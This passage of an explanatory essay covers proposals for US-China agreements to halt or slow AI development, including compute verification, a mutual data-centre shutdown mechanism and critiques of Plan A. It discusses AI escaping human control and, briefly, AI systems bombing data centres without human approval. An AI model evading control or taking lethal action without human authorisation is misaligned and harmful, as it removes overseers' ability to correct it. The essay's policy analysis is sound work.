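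Without the proposed restrictions on research, the limits on chips would soon be too loose, because each year developers need only about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same result. At that rate, after one year about five chips could do the work of the 16 allowed outside monitored buildings, and after three years a single chip would be more than enough. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think it is more practical to watch the researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

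Proponents of such an agreement admit that the United States would give up its lead, that everyone would lose useful new AI, and that inspections could expose secrets. Members would respond to a breach with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then take other steps to disrupt the forbidden work. These measures would be much more effective against a small country than against the United States or China.

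The halt would also leave the chips intact, so a government that openly abandoned it could start a large training run almost immediately. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, that government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the hardware so that people can use today's AI, and they rely on strong verification and a firm will to enforce the rules. But inspectors can only report a forbidden run, and other governments would still have to stop it in time.

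Only a government that took the danger of extinction seriously would accept these terms. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough, so they proposed reaching the halt in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building. They argued that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade both governments to agree.

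### The slowdown in Plan A

Plan A would let AI keep improving, but at a controlled speed. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, and each would send almost all its chips to data centres that the other could audit. They would cap how capable models could be and raise the cap at the same rate in both countries. Existing companies would still train and sell models. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the cap for several years at about the level of the best human experts, while people and AI systems worked out how to make superintelligence safe.

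*Introducing Plan A* argues that China might accept an agreement because it would share American fears about losing control of AI and would expect to lose an open race, so an enforced tie would leave it better off. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* replies that the terms most attractive to China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

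The change in computing power would be large. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the shares:

| | Before the agreement | In 2040 under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% |

Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but fears that China would be in a much stronger position to win if the agreement collapsed.

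One of Plan A's authors has responded to a related objection, that China may not expect to fall behind. The author argues that the country that is behind usually has more reason to want an agreement, so if China caught up, the United States would become more interested in one. This is reasonable, but both governments have to want the agreement at the same time. That may be most likely when they are nearly level, which is also when an agreement is harder to keep in Gan's model.

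Plan A also leaves open how the two governments would settle disagreements. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, objects that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve such arguments. The Plan A author replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited better proposals.

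Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project while they were allies, but the two countries' officials still coordinated constantly. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials dealing with each other every day. The team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

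### Making a collapse less dangerous

Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be faster than the one the agreement had prevented. Forethought's estimate of how much faster assumes that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

| When the agreement collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
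|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

Plan A's answer is to let each country disable the data centres that its rival builds after signing. If the agreement failed, both would return to roughly the computing power they had before it. The arrangement would work as follows:

1. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. China puts its own in Canada, within easy reach of the United States.
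2. The chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government.
3. If China detects an American violation, it stops sending the messages and destroys the American data centres. The United States can do the same to China.
4. Each country keeps a reserve of stored chips, about as large as its stock before the agreement.

Placing American computers abroad would let China destroy them without attacking American territory, which would make a wider war less likely. But a government could still treat the loss of its most valuable computers as an act of war. Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree to host computers that might be attacked.

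If an intelligence explosion took only days, inspectors would have to detect it and the other government would have to act within hours. A country that cheated could also secretly disable the shutdown system or send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its chips.

Forethought worries even more that the victim of cheating would choose not to act. If the United States cheated and pulled ahead, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their new model elsewhere. China's computing power would also fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because its stored reserve is much smaller. To stop a quick recovery, the two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, and with them most of their economies. A Chinese leader might reasonably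 decide to race instead.

Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear rivals from attacking first, but under an AGI agreement it could stop the honest country from punishing a cheater. That country's threat to punish is believable only if its leaders still think that a fast race would probably end with nobody in control.

One possible fix Forethought mentions is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would conflict with the pledge Bessent described in November, that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes.

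Someone could also exploit the system for another purpose. *Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China might trigger the destruction deliberately if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Beijing might in turn worry that an unstable American president could switch off China's data centres.

Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite approach, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, there would then be much less unused computing power for a race. The drawbacks are that algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, and that AI built this way may be harder for people to understand. But governments could allow more chips later if this approach failed, whereas destroying valuable existing data centres would be very hard.

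### Whether fear of AI would be enough

Some advocates of restraint think the two governments would not need to trust each other. Neither an American president nor the Chinese Communist Party gains anything if a domestic company builds an AI that nobody can control. Each government could therefore ban such systems at home for its own protection, then work with the other to stop everyone else. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for cases where losing control would be harmful enough. The Center for American Progress adds that a rogue AI could threaten the party's rule, and that Beijing probably worries more about a reckless American lab than about its own companies.

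This argument works only if governments are very sure of the danger. A participant in a discussion of Plan A with the AI Futures Project pointed out that a government must be much more convinced of the danger to hold back alone than to sign a deal. Suppose an American president thinks there is a 20 percent chance that superintelligence would escape human control. That is ample reason to sign a treaty that stops both countries from building it. But if China was going to build superintelligence anyway, American restraint would not remove the danger, and China would get the benefits if all went well.

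A government can also fear superintelligence and still want a slightly stronger system than its rival has. Friedman argues that a common danger does not settle who should keep the lead. Suppose both countries have models at level 70 on some scale and expect to lose control at 100. Neither wants to reach 100, but each would feel safer at 80 if the other were at 75, so they could push each other steadily upwards, and the dangerous level might turn out to be 85. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because, they stress, nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Fear gives both governments a reason to stop, but they would still have to agree on the level.

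A government that is worried enough could take the first step alone. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. But the offer could not stay open for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, while Gan uses 12 months as an example. If China had not agreed by then, the United States would have to resume development or risk falling behind.
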